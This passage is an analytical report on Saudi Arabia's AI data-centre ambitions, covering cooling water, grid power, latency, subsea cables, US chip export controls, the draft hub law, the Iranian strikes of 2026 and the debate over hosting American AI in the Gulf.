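Desalinating the water would take little energy. Modern reverse osmosis plants, which push seawater through membranes, typically use 3 to 4 kWh per cubic metre. For 70,000 cubic metres a day, that is a steady 10 MW or so, or 1% of the site's IT load. Lifting the water to Riyadh, about 600 metres above sea level, would add roughly 6 MW, plus the power needed to overcome friction in several hundred kilometres of pipe. Evaporative cooling would therefore save electricity overall if it lowered the PUE by more than about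 0.02. It would easily do so at a site that uses chillers to keep its liquid coolant cool, but might not at one with 45°C coolant, because dry coolers are already efficient at that temperature for most of the year.

The price of water is also unlikely to deter a developer. At an assumed $2 per cubic metre, using water at the highest rate in the table would cost $51 million a year, or 0.6% of the annual cost of the 1 GW site that Epoch AI modelled.

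Local supply is a more serious problem. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest independent criticism of the industry's water use, although it is about public water systems in the United States. A town has to build pipes and treatment plants for the hottest day, so a data centre that uses little water over a year can still place a heavy demand on them. The paper describes one American site with a "closed-loop, liquid-cooled system that recirculates the same water". The site still needs up to 8 million gallons a day (about 30,000 cubic metres) for evaporative cooling in the hottest weather, because only the servers' loop is closed and the outdoor equipment evaporates water.

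Masanet estimates that a 100 MW site needs at most 1.5 million litres of water for the first fill of its closed chilled-water loop. Evaporative cooling at the upper Saudi figure would use that much in about five hours.

An operator can also use evaporative cooling only in hot weather. When Zhang and colleagues switched the sprays on only above 30°C, median water use across the climates they studied fell by 98%. A Saudi site would save less, because it has far more hours above 30°C, and the water company would still have to meet peak demand.

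For a 100 MW site in Riyadh, the size of Humain's Al-Saad project, the upper figure comes to 7,000 cubic metres a day. The city's ability to supply that in August depends on nearby pipes and storage. MCIT promises to approve connections to treated water within 11 weeks, but it does not say how much spare capacity each site has, or whether "treated" means desalinated seawater or reclaimed wastewater. If it means wastewater, data centres would compete less with households for drinking water.

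Coastal sites such as Oxagon could also pass their heat to seawater and return the water to the sea, a method Masanet describes as less common than cooling towers. Dry cooling is the obvious way to save water inland. Critics object that it merely moves water use to the power stations that supply the extra electricity, but *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) finds that it still saves water overall if the PUE stays at or below about 1.5, a level that new Saudi sites should be able to meet. The objection is also weaker where power stations use seawater for cooling. The bigger drawback in Saudi Arabia is that dry-cooled sites need the most electricity on hot afternoons, when demand for air conditioning is also high.

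### Whether the grid has enough power

Saudi data centres used about 2.8 TWh of electricity in 2024, or 0.85% of the national total. Alshehri and colleagues project that they will use between 10.2 and 42.2 TWh in 2030, or 2.8–11.6% of the total. The lowest projection is based on 1,050 MW of capacity and no major expansion of AI data centres, and the highest on 4,100 MW, with every announced AI project complete. In a middle scenario, 2,000 MW of capacity would use about 20 TWh. Better cooling and design would cut the middle and highest projections by 13%.

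An annual 42.2 TWh is an average load of 4.8 GW, well below the 12.8 GW that MCIT advertises as available. Still, the estimate Al-Kinani reported, of 2.5 to 5 GW of extra generating capacity, is plausible. Reaching 3 GW means adding about 2.5 GW of IT load, which would draw 3.5 GW at a peak PUE of 1.4.

If 12.8 GW were spare all year, the kingdom would not need new power stations for its planned data centres. The surplus is probably seasonal. National consumption of 333 TWh in 2024 equals an average of 38 GW, but demand rises far above that in summer, so much of the capacity built to meet the summer peak is idle in winter. Data centres need slightly more power in summer than in winter, so only capacity that is spare on the hottest afternoons can supply them without new power stations or batteries. MCIT does not state whether its figure refers to those hours, or whether it includes power stations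 still under construction.

Data centres could help by using less power at the peak. Alshehri and colleagues cite a Deloitte estimate that AI data centres could make room for about 126 GW of new data centre load, without major network upgrades, by cutting 1% of their electricity use during the busiest hours. Operators can pause some training jobs or batch work for an hour or two, and can chill water at night and store it for the afternoon. Pausing chips is expensive, but losing a little output may cost less than waiting for a new substation.

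Saudi Arabia plans to expand its transmission lines from 96,496 km in 2024 to 160,000 km by 2030, an increase of two-thirds, and its substations from 1,235 to 1,650. Joudah (2026) reports in *Saudi Arabia upgrading 50% of power grid as demand climbs* that the work affects half the grid. Nexithon Technologies sees Humain's loan for substations and power lines as a bet that grid connections will replace chips as the bottleneck.

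All of this needs equipment that is scarce worldwide. Alshehri and colleagues note that utilities and developers wait more than two years for high-voltage transformers, and gas turbine manufacturers have record backlogs. Someone who orders a transformer after signing with MCIT could wait for most of the promised 30 months. The state can shorten that wait by ordering equipment before it has a customer, and a loan for 1 GW of future connections suggests that it is starting to do so.

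Bruch of Siemens Energy bases his claim of a Saudi lead over the United States on this kind of planning. He told Arab News that Saudi Arabia has clear infrastructure targets to 2030, which make projects easier to carry out. His company is spending $150 million to expand its Dammam site, including a new factory for large transformers. The factory could shorten waiting times, but it will not help developers who need transformers now.

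His argument is more persuasive when the comparison is with Europe. Developers can wait seven to ten years for a grid connection in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, according to MEED's *AI is creating a grid capacity problem* (2026), and the Netherlands and Frankfurt have effectively stopped new connections until at least 2030. A Saudi project that ran a year or two late would still open well before a project joining one of those queues now.

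### How far away the customers can be

MCIT says that more than 3 billion people live within 5,000 km of the kingdom and can be reached with a latency (the delay before data arrives) of about 30 milliseconds (ms). It does not specify whether this is one way or a round trip. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so 5,000 km takes 25 ms one way and 50 ms for a round trip. A 30 ms round trip is therefore impossible for people more than 3,000 km away. Data could travel 5,000 km one way in 30 ms only if the cable route were at most 20% longer than a straight line, and a route that long would leave no time for equipment along the way.

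A user notices the round-trip delay, because a request has to reach the data centre before the answer can come back. The next table gives the minimum possible delays from Riyadh, assuming a straight-line path.

| City | Distance from Riyadh | One way | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mumbai | 2,800 km | 14 ms | 28 ms |
| London | 4,900 km | 25 ms | 49 ms |
| New York | 10,500 km | 53 ms | 105 ms |
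| San Francisco | 13,000 km | 65 ms | 130 ms |

Actual delays are longer because cables follow coastlines and seabeds. *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand* (2026) also lists indirect routing, congestion and the way networks connect to each other as causes. Round trips between users and cloud data centres typically take 50 to 150 ms, and those between continents can exceed 200 ms, according to *Solving AI Foundational Model Latency with Telco Infrastructure* (2025).

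The delay caused by distance hardly matters for much AI work. The chips in a training cluster exchange data constantly and have to be close together, but the company training the model can be on another continent. The delay also matters little for batch jobs, such as classifying millions of documents overnight, and for most long tasks by AI agents. An agent that repeatedly calls software elsewhere is delayed on each call, but a thousand calls at 200 ms each would add only a little over three minutes to a job lasting several hours.

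A chatbot can run in a data centre far from its users. *AI-Native 6G for Distributed Intelligence* (2026) compares different AI services and finds that deep reasoning takes much longer to finish an answer than a coding chat, though the first word arrives about as quickly. If an answer takes 30 seconds, users won't notice another 100 ms of network delay. But in the same tests, every measure of response time for real-time voice worsened on poor networks. People usually leave about 200 ms between turns in conversation, so a 150 ms round trip uses up most of that pause, even before counting the model's processing time. Real-time voice therefore needs a nearby data centre, as do live translation, online games and remote control of machines.

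*WANSpec* (2026) measured how long Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, took to produce its first token in different AWS regions over three days. Response times generally rose with distance, but some regions were so busy that a data centre on another continent responded sooner. Spare Saudi capacity could therefore attract European or Indian customers for ordinary chatbot traffic, while providers of voice services would favour sites nearer their users.

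### Subsea cables and land routes

Sixteen active subsea cable systems connect Saudi Arabia to the rest of the world, landing in five cities on the Red Sea and the Gulf. Many of the cables share the same narrow stretches of water, so the network is less resilient than their number suggests.

Cables through the Red Sea have failed repeatedly. In early 2024 three cables off the coast of Yemen broke, probably because a ship damaged in a Houthi attack dragged its anchor across the seabed, and repairs took months. In September 2025 more cables failed near Jeddah. Microsoft rerouted data but warned customers of its Azure cloud to expect higher latency on traffic through the Middle East. Breaks like these usually make a data centre slower to reach, and would cut it off only if the remaining routes also failed or ran out of capacity.

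The Gulf coast's chokepoint is the Strait of Hormuz, where five major cables cross close together in Omani waters, as the consultant Lina Tayara writes in Arab News' *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push*. During the 2026 war, which also brought attacks on data centres, repair ships largely stopped work there. Alcatel Submarine Networks, a cable manufacturer, suspended a regional project in March, saying the war was beyond its control.

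Saudi Arabia is better placed than its smaller neighbours because it has coasts on both the Gulf and the Red Sea, and overland fibre between them. If the Gulf cables fail, a site in Dammam can send traffic to Jeddah and then north towards Egypt and Europe, without passing through Hormuz or the southern Red Sea. Traffic to Asia is harder to protect, since the direct sea routes pass through one of those two places.

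Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE are also paying for overland fibre through Syria, Iraq and East Africa, and MCIT plans to go from three international routes to seven by 2030. A land route through Syria could reach the Mediterranean without using the Red Sea. It would cross a country still recovering from civil war, but its risks would be largely separate from those at sea, so the land and sea routes would be less likely to fail at the same time. Tayara cites a warning from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, that prolonged instability could lead investors to build cables that bypass the Gulf, which would leave Saudi data centres with fewer direct connections to their customers.

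## What Saudi data centres would change about where advanced AI runs

If Saudi Arabia has 3 GW of AI data centres by the end of 2030, as MCIT plans, it will probably hold between 1% and 3% of the world's AI capacity, according to a rough calculation from Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 needed about 30 GW, counting whole facilities. Its database of large sites now lists 99, with a total facility capacity of 20.4 GW. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the database covered 44% of the world's AI compute in September. If the database now covers roughly the same share of power, the world total is about 46 GW.

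The Saudi target would be 6.5% of that, but the total will be much larger by 2030. If the world keeps adding 16 GW a year, as it did in 2026, the total will be about 110 GW and the Saudi share 2.7%. If capacity instead keeps growing by half each year, the total will be about 230 GW and the share 1.3%. If the 3 GW means IT load alone, the range is more like 2% to 4%. Recent chip sales suggest the Saudi share will be near the lower end. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and only part of that growth comes from chips that do more work per watt.

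The United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Even if every Saudi megawatt replaced an American one, the American share would fall by only a few percentage points. The Gulf as a whole could matter more, since Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE together plan 8 to 10 GW. But Josh You, in Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), doubts the region would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres, because its economies produce only about 2% of world output.

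For the most advanced AI, the size of the largest single site matters as well as the national total. The table compares the biggest American campuses with Saudi projects. The American figures are Epoch AI's estimates of IT load, and the planned ones come from its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The Saudi companies do not say whether their figures also refer to IT load.

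| Site | Operating in November 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | Not among the five largest | 2,263 MW in 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| Together AI and Humain, Saudi Arabia | None | 250 MW in 2027 |
| Humain and DataVolt, Oxagon | None | 100 MW in 2028, 1,500 MW eventually |

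The two largest planned American campuses would together have more capacity in 2028 than Saudi Arabia wants nationwide by 2030. The American plans could also be delayed. OpenAI's Stargate programme is heading for more than 9 GW by 2029 but had only 0.3 GW running in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

### The kingdom as landlord

Jesse Marks, writing for AGSI, compares Saudi Arabia's likely role to a landlord's. The kingdom would rent out powered sites on its own terms, and foreign companies would install their own chips there, run their AI on them and find the users. This is a smaller role than being a third AI power beside the United States and China, but Marks thinks it could be lucrative and fund a move into research and chip design. He cites Singapore as a country that built skills and companies around foreign investment, and Ireland as one that has hosted foreign data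 centres for decades without gaining much technical depth.

Comparing Humain to a landlord understates its risk in one respect, because Humain plans to buy many of the chips itself. An ordinary landlord who loses a tenant still has a building that will last for decades, but Humain would also be left with billions of dollars' worth of chips that lose value each year.

Marks sets four tests of whether the position will last: the cost of power at scale, the number of customers, Chinese demand, and the choice between training and inference. He worries about the growing cost of the state's power subsidy, but electricity is too small a share of total cost for this test to matter much on its own.

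Finding enough customers is harder. Marks writes that American frontier labs (the companies developing the most advanced models) have committed to getting most of their training compute through 2027 from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Broadcom. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute, so a newcomer has to win these companies as tenants or take business from them. Saudi sites could reach a broader market by selling inference to ordinary businesses, but they would compete on price and response time with large clouds in Virginia, Dublin and Singapore. Marks doubts that regional demand alone can fill the 1.9 GW that Humain wants by 2030. The three foreign buyers with stated capacities would use a combined 350 MW, less than a fifth of that total.

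### Why frontier training is harder to attract

Distance is no obstacle to training, as Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out, so in principle training should go wherever power is cheap and quick to obtain. But several other considerations keep it in the United States.

The most advanced training runs need very large clusters, and Saudi Arabia's first sites will be a fraction of the size of the American ones. Developers could in principle link several sites. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first. There are also few training customers, and each needs the newest chips and a dependable supply of the next generation, so a data centre operator that can't promise those chips has little to offer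 them.

A training cluster also holds a lab's most valuable secrets before anyone outside the lab has seen the finished model. These include the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which are enough to run it. Yusuf Mahmood of the research organisation RAND told Transformer that weights would be much harder to protect abroad. Another researcher, Konstantin Pilz, added that American intelligence would be less able to investigate or prevent a theft there.

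Running only inference in Saudi Arabia would still expose a model's weights to theft, because a data centre needs a copy of them to answer requests. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes per parameter, take up 2 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in under three minutes. The safest work to send abroad is therefore inference on open models, whose weights anyone can already download, or on older models whose theft would do a lab little harm.

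The contracts so far fit this split. Marks finds that the announced training partnerships are thin and that inference contracts are substantially larger. The split may also hurt Saudi Arabia less than it once would have, if inference becomes the bigger market. Brookings cites a McKinsey projection that inference will use more energy than training from 2027, and a study by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute that found the trend unclear.

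### Who controls the chips

Saudi Arabia depends on the US government for the most important equipment in its data centres, advanced chips. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to Humain and to G42, the UAE's leading AI company. Hancock does not make clear whether that limit applies to each company or to both combined. Earlier on the day of the authorisation, Humain had said that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips.

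Humain's latest agreement with Nvidia allots 14 MW to about 6,000 current chips, or 2.3 kW each including supporting equipment. At that rate, the 35,000 chips Washington approved in 2025 would use about 82 MW, less than 3% of the 3 GW target for 2030. Reaching the target would take about 1.3 million current chips. Together AI's data centre alone is due to have 120,000, more than three times the number approved in 2025. Unless Washington has since approved more, most of the planned Saudi capacity still needs licences, either for Humain or for tenants who bring their own chips.

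The approval also requires both companies to meet the Commerce Department's "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, has urged the department to publish them. For now, a prospective tenant can't tell what would cause Humain to lose its supply.

A second set of controls took effect on 19 November 2026. Companies now need an American licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to businesses that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Previously, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not legally import. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule says its purpose is to close this gap (BIS, 2026).

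The rule largely settles Marks's test of Chinese demand. He had argued that Chinese AI companies, which are short of chips, would be the most natural customers for spare Gulf capacity. Humain has promised not to build on Chinese technology, but it could rent American chips to Chinese customers without breaking that promise. It would now need American permission to rent those customers any significant amount. Saudi Arabia can still sell to Chinese companies on a small scale, or serve them with Chinese chips, but using Chinese chips would put its American supply at risk.

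The same rule restores licence requirements for exports to three groups of countries. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the researcher Lennart Heim named Saudi Arabia, among other countries, when describing how the controls expanded to two of those groups in 2023. The rule also adds requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, some of which compete with the Gulf for data centres. But qualifying customers with American headquarters are exempt in those five countries, according to Morrison Foerster. An American cloud company might therefore find it easier to send chips to Malaysia than to Saudi Arabia, regardless of power prices.

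Congress may tighten supply further. Hancock reports that lawmakers want to add several chip-control bills to the annual defence bill. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told her that Humain's and G42's deals should be more durable because they rest on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment also expects Nvidia to honour its existing contracts, but he expects more checks on how customers use the chips and fewer announcements of new deals.

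### Whose law would govern the models

To address worries about control, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025. It would allow foreign data to be stored in the kingdom under foreign law, an arrangement similar to an embassy, and it defines three kinds of hub.

- A private hub is for a foreign government's own use, under an agreement between the two states, and that government's law applies inside it.
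- An extended hub also rests on an agreement between states, but an approved company runs it, again under the foreign country's law.
- A virtual hub is a service run by a provider in Saudi Arabia. The customer's data falls under the law of a foreign state that the kingdom has designated, and that state's courts can issue orders about it.

It is unclear whether the law is in force. MCIT's August 2026 catalogue offers special legal status under it. But *If Compute is the New Oil*, an analysis from shortly before the war by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, still called these "digital embassies" proposals.

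The extended and virtual hubs are the most relevant categories for an American lab's model weights. American law would govern weights in an extended hub if Saudi Arabia had signed an agreement with the United States, and in a virtual hub if Saudi Arabia had designated the United States. A site without hub status would remain under ordinary Saudi law. Marks notes that existing Saudi data protection law covers personal data and was not written for frontier models. He finds no settled answer to whether Saudi Arabia could block an American demand to disclose a model trained there.

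On paper, the draft would give foreign courts authority over the data. But the Saudi state would still control the land and the electricity, and a foreign company would have to trust it to respect the arrangement in a dispute. American export rules would continue to apply to the chips.

### The Iranian strikes of March 2026

The war tested the Gulf's claim to be a safe place for foreign companies' data centres. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February, and on 1 March Iranian drones damaged three AWS data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Brookings reports that the strikes caused structural damage and interrupted power, and that fire suppression systems caused water damage. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* reports that the outages disrupted banking, payments and consumer services, and that AWS advised customers to consider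 moving their workloads out of the Middle East.

No account of the strikes names a Saudi data centre among those hit, and the 29 technology targets on a list Iran published were in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel. Joseph Farsakh, who wrote the CSIS analysis, argues that Iran attacked Saudi Arabia less fiercely than the UAE because the kingdom had kept more distance from Israel and the United States. Saudi Arabia might lose that protection if its plan to export computing power succeeds. Iranian state media justified the Bahrain strike by alleging that the site supported American military operations, and a Saudi campus full of American AI systems would invite the same accusation. The kingdom's infrastructure is within reach of attack. In 2019, drone strikes on two oil processing plants disrupted nearly half of Saudi oil production.

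The damage to computing was limited. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reports, citing the research firm DC Byte, that only a handful of the Gulf's 233 data centres suffered any effects and that operators rerouted major workloads. But the sites that Iran hit were ordinary cloud facilities, according to Epoch AI, so the episode offers an AI company only limited reassurance. While a bank can move its services to spare servers elsewhere, a company with 100,000 scarce AI chips in one building may have nowhere to move its work. It can save copies of a training run in another country, but it cannot resume at full speed without a similar cluster.

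Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran's attacks were meant to frighten off investors and failed. He writes that the Gulf still has the same capital, energy and location, and that its air defences worked. Of the 2,201 ballistic missiles Iran had launched by 6 May, 150 got through, as did 253 of its 5,208 drones. He concludes that defending AI data centres is "eminently feasible".

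Those rates are less comforting for a single valuable site. If each drone has a 4.9% chance of getting through, and the chances are independent, an attack by 20 drones has about a 63% chance of landing at least one. A hit can stop the chips without destroying them. Brookings points out that losing transformers, generators or cooling can take a large cluster offline. Soliman himself recommends spreading capacity over several sites, with backup power and stronger buildings. Saudi Arabia has the land for this, but spreading capacity out makes it harder to build the very large clusters that frontier training needs.

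Investment decisions since the strikes partly support him. Brookfield Asset Management confirmed that its $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund would go ahead. Humain's agreements with Together AI, Nebius and the unnamed American customer all came after the fighting began. But Together AI and Nebius are specialist cloud providers, and Soliman found in May that many of the largest American technology companies were keeping quiet or waiting. Some money went elsewhere, and one private equity manager told Semafor that investor interest in European data centres had exceeded expectations. The World Economic Forum (2026) predicted a lasting slowdown in which investors favour places that are easier to protect and insure. The Saudi deals suggest that it was too pessimistic about smaller buyers, though its prediction may still hold for the largest ones.

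### Whether American AI should move to the Gulf

Opposition in Washington predates the war. In *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) argued that the United States had spent half a century trying to escape dependence on Gulf oil and should not now come to depend on the region for AI. They thought Saudi Arabia might be an even less reliable partner than the UAE. China is its largest trading partner and the biggest buyer of its oil, and Riyadh has strengthened its ties with Russia since the invasion of Ukraine.

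They also argued that AI chips are scarce, so every chip sold to the Gulf is one fewer for an American company. This argument is weaker if Saudi Arabia exports the computing power than if it keeps it for domestic use. When Together AI rents chips in Saudi Arabia, an American company still gets to use them. The United States therefore keeps much of the computing power, though it gives up some control over the machines.

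Soliman replies that Gulf capacity extends the American technology base. *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (Soliman, 2026) describes the region as an "external accelerator" that pays for data centres, which run on American chips and spread American standards through the Middle East, South Asia and Africa. Soliman (2025) warned that China would fill the gap if Washington refused.

The force of this warning depends on whether China has enough chips to sell. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. These estimates support Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, who said in 2025 that China could not meet even its own demand. China could still supply the Gulf with AI models and modest amounts of hardware, but it can't fill gigawatts of Saudi data centres soon, so Washington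 can set strict terms.

Brookings sorts the risks of hosting into theft, foreign jurisdiction, long-term dependency and physical attack. It says their severity depends on who runs a site and what it is used for, and does not treat any of them as a reason to rule out overseas sites altogether. Theft and physical attack matter even for a single site if it holds a frontier model. Dependency grows with the amount of computing hosted, and with 1–3% of world capacity, Saudi Arabia would be far from Taiwan's position in chip manufacturing.

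Marks thinks a country that hosts data centres has more power than an oil exporter, because its tenants' data, models and customers are all on its property. But a tenant can move its models and much of its data out by cable. Replacement chips are much harder to find, so a tenant would depend on Riyadh most during a chip shortage. Riyadh would depend on Washington, since it needs new American chips every few years to keep its data centres competitive.

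Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed a compromise in which American companies could build some data centres with Gulf partners but would keep their largest and most sophisticated operations elsewhere. Emirati companies would get only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. In return, Gulf states would stop investing in Chinese AI and chips, adopt export controls and let American officials inspect how the machines are used. Saudi Arabia could still build a large inference business on those terms.
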